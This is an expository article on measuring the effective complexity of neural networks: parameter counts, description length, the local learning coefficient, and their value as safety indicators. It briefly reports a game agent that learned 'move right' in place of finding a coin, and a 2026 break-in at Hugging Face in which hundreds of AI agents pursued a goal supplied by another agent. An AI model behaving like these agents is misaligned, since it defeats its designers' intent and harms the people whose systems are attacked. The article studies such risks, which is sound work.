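# Measures of Effective Complexity in Neural Networks as Safety Indicators

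## Why a network's complexity might matter for safety

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, up to trillions in the largest systems. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights. A trained network often needs far fewer parameters than it has. As evidence, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, cite pruning, in which engineers delete parameters from a finished network, and distillation, in which they train a smaller network to copy a larger one. The amount of information in a trained network therefore seems only loosely related to its parameter count.

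A network's effective complexity is how much of its capacity it really uses to do what it does. Researchers try to measure it with description length, effective dimension and the local learning coefficient, and they compare these with the parameter count, which misses it. Some hope such measures could also serve as safety indicators, meaning measurements that shift a well-informed estimate of how predictable or dangerous a system is. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction to the local learning coefficient, opens with a question of this kind: if two models behave alike on every test, could measuring their internals help predict whether they will go on behaving alike?

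### From complexity to harm

The belief that complexity is a warning sign is older than modern AI, and writers on AI have adopted it in a fairly blunt form. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, an essay from August 2022, lists complexity among the properties that might make an AI system dangerous. It argues that more complex systems are harder to predict and therefore more likely to do something undesirable or catastrophic, so a more complex system is more dangerous, other things being equal. Its example measure of complexity is the number of parameters in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) likewise cites the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, when it calls AI systems highly complex.

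Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, say that risk tends to rise with complexity and give an example from control engineering. Simple controllers such as thermostats had run for years without surprises. Adaptive controllers, which re-estimate their model of a machine while running it, could work normally for a long time, suddenly oscillate, and then settle again. During the quiet periods, the controller received too little information to keep its estimates accurate, so they drifted. The added complexity made possible a failure that the simpler design could not have.

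This argument has two links, one from complexity to unpredictability and one from unpredictability to harm, and they need different evidence.

Among these writers, Jacob Steinhardt makes the fullest case for linking complexity to unpredictability, in *complex systems are hard to control*. He treats a neural network as a complex adaptive system, like a financial market or an ecosystem, because its many components adjust to one another during training. The large-scale behaviour of such a system is hard to explain from the behaviour of its parts, and feedback between the parts can turn a small change into a large one. Nobody can then trace a failure to one faulty component. A commenter on the post objected that the thesis is partly circular, because people tend to define complexity as difficulty of understanding.

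The objection that this reasoning is circular has some force. Bianchi and colleagues write that deep networks have "unknown complexity" because nobody can directly interpret their output on unseen inputs, which is close to saying that the networks are unpredictable. A measure computed from weights and data avoids this circularity because its definition doesn't refer to human understanding. Its connection to unpredictability is then no longer true by definition, so researchers have to test it.

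Counting parts may also not measure the right thing. The accident theory that Bianchi and colleagues apply comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his theory, complexity depends on how parts interact. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. The line may have many parts, but a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. The chemical plant feeds waste heat from one stage into another, so two small faults can combine in a way no designer foresaw. By this standard, a count of 175 billion parameters measures a network's size, and whether it also measures complexity depends on how the parameters work together.

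"Unpredictable" can mean that a model's abilities are hard to forecast before it is trained, or that a trained model's behavior is hard to foresee on an input nobody has tried. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe the first problem. They observe that a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power, but the particular abilities that come with the extra scale are hard to foresee. GPT-3 resembled earlier models in structure, yet at its larger size it could learn a new task from a handful of examples. A safety team with a finished model faces the second problem. Evidence about one problem does not necessarily apply to the other, and measurements of a trained network bear mainly on the second.

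A finished model's simplicity may not be evidence that it is safe. Levine (2026) recounts a standard example in *Math for AI Safety*. An agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it ignored the coin when the coin was moved elsewhere. "Move right" is arguably a simpler rule than the intended one, "find the coin". If such cases are common, low complexity could sometimes accompany the unexpected behavior that a safety indicator is meant to detect.

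The link from unpredictability to harm is weaker still, at least for properties measured on a network in isolation. In Perrow's theory, complexity is dangerous in combination with tight coupling, where one part's failure spreads to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, someone else can take the class. Even a serious accident needs further conditions to become a catastrophe. According to *Accidents, Normal*, after the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with comparable potential for harm. None became a comparable catastrophe, because some necessary condition, such as the right wind or a nearby population, was missing.

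Williams and Yampolskiy make this separation in their scheme for rating AI systems. They score complexity of interaction and coupling from 1 to 5 each, and separately assess how much damage a hostile person could do with whatever the AI controls. Kolt and colleagues likewise expect less severe risks from systems in closed settings.

*Where are the red lines for AI?* disagrees and deliberately leaves connection to the outside world off its list, pointing out that dynamite is dangerous even with no lit match beside it. That is a fair rule for deciding what nobody should build. For estimating how likely harm is, though, it omits most of what the accident researchers found to matter, and their view is the better guide to what a complexity measurement could show. Coupling also changes faster than networks do. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, since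 few systems chained them together. By July 2026, in the break-in at the model-hosting site Hugging Face that Levine describes, hundreds of AI agents were pursuing a goal that another agent had supplied.

Predictable systems can also cause harm. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of an autonomous weapon, which kills when it works correctly. Even a perfect measure of predictability would not identify that danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety engineering to AI, makes the related point that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. A complexity measure can therefore inform at most the part of a risk estimate that comes from unpredictability. The rest has to come from what the system can do and what it has access to.

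### Loss and its landscape

All the measures except the parameter count depend on the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, the loss is usually a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over many predictions. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss and makes those changes.

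The loss landscape is the loss pictured as a surface. With two parameters, each point on a horizontal plane is one possible setting of both, and the height of the surface above that point is the loss there. A real network's landscape has one horizontal axis for each of its many parameters, so nobody can draw it, but the same terms still apply. A minimum, written w*, is a setting whose loss is no higher than that of any nearby setting, and training ideally ends at or near one.

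The loss has no slope at a smooth minimum, so its shape nearby is described first by its curvature. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss at a point, with a row and a column for every parameter. Its eigenvalues, written h, give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. A large eigenvalue means the loss climbs steeply when the parameters move in that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means the loss has no second-order curvature in that direction, so it may be perfectly level or may at first rise more slowly than any parabola.

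Neural networks normally have many zero eigenvalues, often a majority, according to *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. They arise because different parameter settings can give the same function, so the parameters can move from one setting to another without changing the loss. Statisticians call a model with this property singular. In the resulting picture, described in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), trained solutions lie along extended valleys rather than at the bottoms of separate basins. The theory alone does not establish that these valleys connect across the loss landscape.

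### A bowl and a cross

Two small loss functions make the difference concrete. Lau and colleagues use them to illustrate their measure:

- Loss A = w1² + w2²
- Loss B = w1²w2⁴

Loss landscapes A and B each have two parameters and a minimum at zero, where the loss is also zero. A comes from a model that multiplies one input by w1 and another by w2, then adds the results. Its two inputs are independent and of unit size on average. B comes from a model that multiplies a single input by w1 once and by w2 twice. The correct output is always zero for both models. By parameter count, the two models are equally complex.

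A's loss landscape is a round bowl. Its two terms add, so both weights have to be small for the loss to be small. In B the terms multiply, so one small factor is enough. If either weight is exactly zero, the other can take any value, so the floor of B is a cross made of the two axes. The fourth power widens the arm along which w2 stays near zero, because a w2 of 0.1 contributes a factor of only 0.0001.

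We can measure how much room this leaves by the share of the square with both weights between −1 and 1 where the loss stays below a given tolerance. Elementary integration gives this share for each tolerance.

| Loss below | Share of the square, loss A | Share of the square, loss B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 53% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 19% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 6.2% |

Each time the tolerance tightens by a factor of 100, A's good region shrinks by a factor of 100 and B's by a factor of only about three. At the strictest tolerance in the table, B's good region is nearly 80,000 times as large as A's. A good-enough setting for B can therefore be specified in fewer digits, and in this sense B's solution is simpler. The Hessian at zero shows only part of this contrast. For A, it gives a curvature of 2 in both directions. For B, every entry is zero, which is correct but doesn't show how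 slowly the loss rises or how large the good region is.

### Complexity of what?

People say "the network is complex" and may mean its architecture, one trained setting of its weights, or the function those weights compute.

A network's architecture specifies the number and width of its layers, and so its number of parameters. Training doesn't change the architecture's complexity, so it is the same whether the network has found a rule or memorised noise. Levine notes that large networks can fit training data perfectly even when the labels are random.

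The complexity of a trained setting of the weights depends on how the loss changes around it. But users encounter, and can be harmed by, the network's function, which is its whole input-output behaviour. A measure based on the loss around a setting can give different values for two settings that compute the same function. In model B, for example, the setting where both weights are 0 and the setting where w1 is 0 and w2 is 5 both multiply every input by zero. If w1 changes to 0.1 in each, the loss stays at zero for the first setting but rises to 6.25 for the second.

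Safety concerns a network's behaviour, while description length (in some codes), effective dimension and the local learning coefficient all describe a particular setting of its parameters. To infer behaviour from these measures, we need some reason to think that training favours settings where many nearby settings fit the data about equally well, and that the functions found there have something in common. Levine reports that a theorem establishes the first point for idealised Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit the data. Whether gradient descent also favours such settings is an open question.

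The parameter count, d, measures a network's raw size and depends only on its architecture. It is exact and trivial to compute, so it is the baseline that any other measure has to beat.

Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit a model, or a model together with its data, under an agreed code. A network that still performs well after heavy compression has a short description. The idea has a long history in statistics, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) extends it to singular models.

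Effective dimension is a soft count of the directions in which the loss curves strongly, computed from the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Strongly curved directions count almost fully, and flat ones hardly at all. Because it is based on curvature, it gives no more information than the Hessian does about a point like the centre of B.

The local learning coefficient (LLC, or λ) describes how fast the good region around a minimum shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The table above shows this pattern. A lower LLC means a simpler solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, presents the LLC as a measure of effective local complexity.

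### Three tests for an indicator

Any of these measures might correlate with something in some experiment, but that isn't enough to make it a useful safety indicator. Three tests are reasonable for judging whether it is one.

A complexity measure should measure what it claims to measure, so superficial changes to a network should not affect the measure's value. Lau and colleagues prove that the local learning coefficient (LLC) does not change under any smooth, reversible relabelling of the parameters near the minimum, on the principle that two models which are essentially the same should have the same complexity. Estimates of the LLC, unlike its true value, depend on the settings of the estimation software, and *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* warns users to expect odd results, including negative and infinite values. At the least, estimates should rank solutions in the same order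 as their true LLCs. Toy losses such as A and B are useful because their true LLCs can be worked out by hand.

A complexity measure should also add information beyond size and loss, which developers already have. Across ten networks of increasing size, almost any complexity measure will rise, as will the networks' abilities, and their capacity to do damage may rise too. A correlation between the measure and the damage would then be no evidence for the measure, because size would predict the damage equally well. The informative comparison is between networks of equal size and equal loss that behave differently. Such networks exist. Levine explains that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any in their training data, depending on which algorithm each has learned.

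Finally, a complexity measure has to be practical to compute on a real model. GPT-3's full Hessian would have about 3 × 10²² entries, too many to store, so any method based on curvature has to approximate. The LLC can be calculated exactly only for small models. The practical estimator samples parameter settings near the trained one, and Lau and colleagues estimate that each sample takes roughly as much computation as one training step, which is little compared with the computation for training. They ran it on simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters, without the usual nonlinear parts, and on image models and transformer language models. GPT-3, already an old model, is 1,750 times larger than the largest of those simplified networks. The estimator also needs the model's weights and a sample of suitable data, so an outside auditor who can only send a model questions and read the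 replies cannot run it.

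## Counting parameters

Most of a network's parameters are in weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. A matrix that turns 2,880 numbers into 4,096 has 2,880 × 4,096 entries, or about 11.8 million parameters. The parameter count is the total number of entries in all the tables. Developers differ about which tables to include, though, and for some models this changes the count by a factor of more than 20.

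OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail to work through these choices. It describes two language models whose weights anyone can download. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.83 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the 120 billion in its name.

### One model, several counts

The model gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts. Each of its 36 layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks four of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The experts and routers hold 114.71 billion parameters, most of which go unused on any one token. OpenAI therefore also reports a count of "active" parameters, which is 5.13 billion, or 4.4% of all the model's parameters.

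Comparisons between models depend heavily on whether we count total or active parameters. gpt-oss-20b has 20.91 billion total parameters and 3.61 billion active ones. gpt-oss-120b is 5.6 times as large by total count, but only 1.4 times as large by active count. The active count roughly determines how much computation each token takes, and the total determines how much memory the model needs. The total is the better choice for measuring complexity, because different tokens go to different experts and all the experts contribute to the model's behaviour.

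A language model also has two large tables tied to its vocabulary. The embedding table converts each token into a list of numbers, and the unembedding table converts the final list into a score for every possible next token. In gpt-oss-120b, each table has 2,880 numbers for each of 201,088 tokens, or 0.58 billion parameters. OpenAI counts the unembedding table as active but not the embedding table, from which the model reads only one row per token.

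In a model of this size, the vocabulary tables hold 1% of the parameters, but in a small model they can hold nearly all of them. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts designs, lists a "10M" model that has 9.7 million parameters with embeddings and 110,900 without. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card for a family of open models, lists the smallest model as having 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with embeddings. "Effective" here means only that the count omits lookup tables, and is unrelated to effective complexity. Google notes that loading the model takes more memory than one would expect from the effective count.

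Developers can raise the parameter count without teaching the model anything. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) adapted an NVIDIA model to Indian languages by adding 32,000 tokens to its vocabulary. This added 172 million parameters to the input and output embedding tables and left the layers between them unchanged. Each new row in the tables began as an average of existing rows.

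Adapters raise a similar problem. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that engineers train on top of a finished model, usually to specialise it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) gives the parameter count for LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter. LoRA stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with m inputs and n outputs, this takes r(m + n) parameters, where r is a small number called the rank. A rank-16 adapter on gpt-oss-120b's attention matrices, which pass information between tokens, would have 11.9 million parameters, about 0.01% of the model. If an engineer keeps the adapter as a separate file, the count rises by that amount, but if she adds the product into the original matrices, the count stays the same even though the model behaves differently.

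Parameters can take up different amounts of storage. OpenAI stores the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each, and the whole file is 60.8 GiB, an average of about 4.5 bits per parameter. At 16 bits each, the same parameters would need 218 GiB and would not fit on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

The table lists these measures for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI publishes the total parameter count, the 5.13 billion active parameters per token and the file size. The other values are calculated from the dimensions in the model card.

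| Convention | Reading |
|---|---|
| All parameters | 116.83 billion |
| All except embedding and unembedding | 115.67 billion |
| Active, with both vocabulary tables | 5.71 billion |
| Active, with unembedding only (OpenAI's choice) | 5.13 billion |
| Active, with neither vocabulary table | 4.55 billion |
| Rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices | 11.9 million |
| File size as published | 60.8 GiB |
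| File size at 16 bits per parameter | 218 GiB |

### What the count bounds

A trained network's weights cannot hold more information than the file that stores them. For gpt-oss-120b, the limit is about 522 billion bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how close training comes to such a limit.

Memorisation is hard to measure on ordinary text, because a network can predict a sentence well either by having stored it or by having learned the language. Morris and colleagues removed the second possibility by training on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. If the trained network gives the correct token a probability of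 one half, a code based on its predictions needs only 1 bit for that token, so the network must have stored the other 10. Adding up these savings over the whole dataset gives the number of memorised bits.

The team trained networks with the design of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, ranging from 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random datasets of increasing size. The networks memorised small datasets completely. With larger ones, the number of memorised bits stopped rising, and the team took the highest value as the network's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the storage raised the capacity by only 9%. These are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more.

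The estimate puts a rough limit on how much training data a model could reproduce from memory. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that text. The same calculation gives 53 gigabytes for gpt-oss-120b, but this figure is much less certain. It extends a result from small networks to a mixture of experts that is nearly 6,000 times larger than any of them and stores each parameter in far fewer bits.

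Later measurements show that the number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. Tan and colleagues repeated the random-token test on a network of 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained the whole network, close to the 2025 figure. LoRA adapters on the same network stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. An adapter on the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers stored 2.03, though both had about 37,000 parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested another family of transformers on random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. A parameter count therefore gives a network's capacity to within a small multiple at best.

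Even a loose bound can be useful. A rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters, and Tan and colleagues calculate that at 2 bits each it could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on medical notes and then publishes the adapter should assume the file could store many of them.

### What the count misses

Capacity is an upper limit, and a network may use very little of it or fill it with useless information. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a network of 1,649,402 parameters on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same design with the same settings.

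Both networks classified all their training images correctly. On new images, the network trained on true labels was right 85.75% of the time, while the one trained on random labels was right 9.78%, about the same as guessing. The two networks had the same parameter count and training accuracy, but one had learned to recognise objects and the other had memorised arbitrary labels. A larger network likewise fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

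The result surprised the researchers, but it looks less strange when the information in the labels is compared with the number of parameters. A random choice among ten labels carries 3.3 bits, so the labels for the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set carry about 166,000 bits in total, or a tenth of a bit per parameter.

In the same experiments, a network with a different design, made of fully connected layers, also fitted the true labels perfectly but classified only 52.39% of new images correctly. It had 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than the first network, but was far less accurate on new images.

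According to the classical account, a network performs about as well on new data as on its training data when its design can express only simple functions and so cannot fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that this account fails here, because the designs that perform well on real labels can also fit random ones. The difference between the two CIFAR-10 networks must lie in the values of their weights, which the parameter count does not measure.

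Tan and colleagues found a similar contrast with more direct relevance to safety. They trained two versions of the same adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, to read fields out of fictitious personnel records, and planted secret codes among the training examples. One version learned by imitating the correct answers, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Both reached 100% accuracy on new records, so neither size nor task accuracy could distinguish them. However, the version trained by imitation had stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets, while the reinforcement-learning version had stored none, because it seldom or never produced the codes by chance and so had little to learn from.

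Pruning also shows that performance need not fall when the parameter count does. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-120b, leaving about 88 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer's output changed without a given expert, and used such scores to decide which experts to drop and how many to drop from each layer. They then trained the smaller model by distillation, using answers that the original had generated, and followed this with a round of reinforcement learning. Across NVIDIA's set of benchmarks, the smaller model's average score was 100.8% of the original's when both reasoned at length and 108.2% when both reasoned briefly.

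Some of that gain may come from the reinforcement learning, which might have improved the original model too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the deleted experts were useless. An average score can also rise while the model gets worse at some things, such as recalling rarely needed facts. But a developer can evidently get these benchmark scores with 29 billion fewer parameters.

Counting only the parameters that training changes does not help either. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 13-parameter adapter (26 bytes) on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Most of the ability was presumably already in the 8 billion unchanged parameters, and the adapter was enough to bring it out. An evaluator could therefore be badly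 wrong to dismiss an adapter because it is small.

### Why keep it

Besides being exact and cheap, the count is available before training begins, whereas the other three measures require a trained network.

Parameter count is also related to capability, most clearly for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 of these models, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, the total count accounted for 67% of the variation and the active count for 41%, which supports using the total to estimate how much knowledge a model has stored. Li also found no sign that newer models answer more accurately than older ones of the same size.

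Skills are less closely tied to size than knowledge is. With long reasoning and no tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7%. On GPQA, a set of science questions that depends more on knowledge, they scored 80.1% and 71.5%. OpenAI attributes this gap to the smaller model's size.

Within one generation of models, scores can still rise quite regularly with size. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the dense (not mixture-of-experts) models in the Gemma 4 family score 60.0%, 69.4%, 77.2% and 85.2%, from smallest to largest. The relation is weaker across generations. Google DeepMind reports 67.6% for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, almost ten points below the new 12-billion-parameter model, though the older model answered without a reasoning stage. Size is therefore a harder baseline to beat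 within one generation than across several.

Rules on frontier models, such as the European Union's AI Act, set thresholds by training compute for similar reasons. Leading developers often do not publish parameter counts.

Counting an open model's parameters takes seconds and doesn't require running the model or supplying data, because the dimensions are usually in a short configuration file. Counting active parameters also requires the number of experts that the router picks, and calculating a storage ceiling requires the precision of each table.

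Outsiders can only estimate the size of a closed model. One approach infers it from the model's speed and price, but Li says this is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Li instead uses factual questions, which anyone with ordinary access to the model can ask. The 90% prediction interval for this method runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions.

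## Measuring description length

Zhang and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on true labels and the other on random ones, have the same number of parameters. Their description lengths might differ, because a sender usually needs fewer bits to transmit a rule than a long list of arbitrary facts.

### From the shortest program to an agreed code

The ideal description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it. The shortest program that prints a typical record of a million coin flips is about as long as the record itself. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. For a neural network, the object is the function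 it computes.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require checking the output of every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can tell them from slow ones. The length of any program that produces the data is still an upper bound. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a computable version that considers only programs within set limits on time and memory. As those limits rise, the computed value falls towards the true one.

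The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which dates from 1978, replaces the programming language with a code chosen in advance. The sender and receiver may agree beforehand on anything that doesn't depend on the data, such as the architecture of a network. The best model is then the one that gives the shortest total message. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the model first and then the data, encoded with the model's help:

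total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

The second term is the training loss expressed in bits. An item to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, and the sum over the dataset is the total loss. The first term penalises complexity. A network that memorises every label reduces the second term to almost nothing, but the first term must then include the information in those labels.

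For neural networks, the first term is the hard one to measure. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) consider a network with a million parameters, each sent as a 32-bit number. Sending the parameters takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels with no model, so this code does not compress the labels.

### Compressing the weights

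One remedy is to make the file smaller. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. Pruning deletes weights, but the sender must then specify which ones remain. If one weight in ten remains, the list of positions alone takes almost half a bit per original weight. Low-rank factorisation replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, as LoRA does for changes to a matrix. At rank 256, this reduces a 2,880-by-4,096 matrix from 11.8 million numbers to 1.8 million.

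These methods usually do some damage to the model, so the length depends on how much damage we accept. Urdshals and colleagues measure length using quantisation, with a fixed tolerance for the largest rise in loss they will allow. They round all the weights to an evenly spaced grid, clipping extreme values at the point that does least harm, and look for the coarsest grid that keeps the loss within the tolerance. A grid with about 16 values takes 4 bits per weight, so the coarsest acceptable grid gives a length for the whole model. They applied the procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, to compare the results with the local learning coefficient.

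Their tolerance was 0.5, near the point where the loss began to climb steeply. If the unit is the nat (1.44 bits), as is usual for language models, a rise of 0.5 lowers the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about 40%, which makes the compressed model noticeably worse than the original. The team reports similar results at other tolerances, but a model could lose much of what it has learned and still stay within a tolerance this loose.

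Coarser rounding seems to remove memorised material first. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on integer sequences, some generated by short arithmetic expressions and others drawn at random from the same integers. As the team rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences far sooner than the structured ones. A network that depends on memorisation should therefore need a finer grid to stay within its tolerance, and so get a longer description, which is how a complexity measure ought to behave.

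A more serious weakness is that the length still grows with the number of parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with billions of parameters that starts from random weights and trains on only a few data points. A sender could transmit this network in very few bits by sending the random seed and the data points, and the receiver could repeat the training. But the network's weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank, and they can be rounded only to a limited extent before the output changes, so weight compression would produce a description billions of bits long for a network that has learned almost nothing.

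### Sending the data instead

The prequential code avoids sending weights. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, such as a set of images, but only the sender has the labels. They start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits a first block of labels, and both train on it with the same settings and random seed, so they get the same partly trained network. The sender uses that network to encode the second block, both train again, and the process repeats until the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network.

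Suppose there are 400 labels in ten classes, sent in four blocks of 100.

| Block | Labels already used for training | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 332 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 200 | 80 |
| 4 | 300 | 50 |
| Total | | 612 |

The sender has no trained network yet, so it encodes the first block with a uniform code, which takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, per label. A uniform code for all 400 labels would take 1,329 bits, so learning has shortened the message by more than half.

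The 612 bits cover both the labels and, indirectly, the network. To separate the two, we can train a final network on all 400 labels and calculate how many bits we would need to encode the same labels with it. Suppose we would need 40. The difference, 572 bits, is the prequential regret, the number of extra bits we needed because we didn't have the final network from the start. Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the amount of information about the labels that the trained weights contain.

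No code can be expected to send random labels in fewer than 1,329 bits, so a network that eventually memorised them all would have a regret of about 1,329 bits or more. This is much higher than the other network's regret, even though both networks have the same architecture.

Blier and Ollivier's main result was that prequential codes for real networks are short. They compared several ways of sending the CIFAR-10 training labels, counting the cost of the model each time:

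| Code | Bits |
|---|---|
| Uniform code, no network | 166,000 |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 428 million |
| Weights after compression | over 14 million |
| Variational code | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 45,300 |

The variational code transmits a probability distribution over each weight, so weights that need little precision take few bits. Researchers had long favoured it, and its training procedure directly minimises the message length. However, it needed about twice as many bits as the prequential code, and its best network classified under 70% of new images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the prequential code. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the prequential code took 4,100 bits and the uniform code took 199,000.

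These figures suggest that the networks in Zhang's experiment might differ widely in regret. With true labels, the regret is at most 45,300 bits, the whole prequential length. With random labels and perfect memorisation, it would be about 166,000 bits or more. The two teams used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of that size should be easy to detect.

A slow start can lengthen a prequential code, because large networks may overfit the first few blocks of data and predict the next ones badly. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network encoded each new label in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 images, but its total code length took 5,000 images to fall to that of the uniform code. Switching models during transmission, for example from a small one to a large one, shortens the code.

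A prequential message encodes only labels, not weights, so it is also unclear what the regret measures. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly answer this by proving that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. Their proof uses a code that gives short descriptions to parameter settings that training is likely to produce. They also compared the regret of image classifiers with their accuracy on fresh data.

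That proof doesn't cover language models, because they don't fit their training text almost perfectly. For a language model that sees each piece of text once, the prequential length is the area under its training loss curve. Part of that area comes from what the model has yet to learn, and the rest comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which keeps adding bits after learning has stopped. Subtracting the final model's loss removes much of this second part, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the result is only a rough estimate, because it doesn't correspond to any message from which a receiver could rebuild the model.

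### Sending only what the network doesn't know

Qiu and colleagues' own method, requential coding, removes the cost of unpredictable text. It uses two networks, a student that the sender wants to transmit and a teacher that trains on real data. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate training batches from a shared random seed, so the receiver can generate the same list.
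2. The sender chooses a candidate by a rule which ensures that, on average, the chosen batches look like samples from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number, and both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

The message length for each step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from student to teacher, which measures how much their predictions differ. If their predictions match exactly, the first candidate can be used, and the message needs almost no bits, however random the text is.

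The team tested requential coding on networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. It was shorter than the weights stored at 4 bits each, while the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights. For language models trained with the most efficient balance of model size and data, the requential code was about 1 bit per parameter.

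Requential code lengths also varied sensibly across datasets. They were short for models trained on random or trivially repeating strings, longer for images and longest for text. Prequential lengths were similar for random strings, images and text because each included the randomness of the data.

The method still overstates complexity because the description length can only grow during training, so it includes things that the student learned early and later forgot. The description is also exact for the student but only approximate for the teacher, so to measure an existing model, researchers would have to use it as the teacher and accept any remaining differences between it and the student.

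### From short codes to guarantees

A short description gives a guarantee about new data. At most 2ᴸ models can have codes of L bits, so if L is small compared with the number of training examples, it is unlikely that any of those models fits the data well by luck. For a classifier whose error rate lies between 0 and 1, the standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

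Here n is the number of independent training examples, and the researchers must fix the code before seeing the data. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a classifier with a 1,000-bit description has an error rate on new data at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. At 200,000 bits the margin is more than 100 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because it is true of any classifier.

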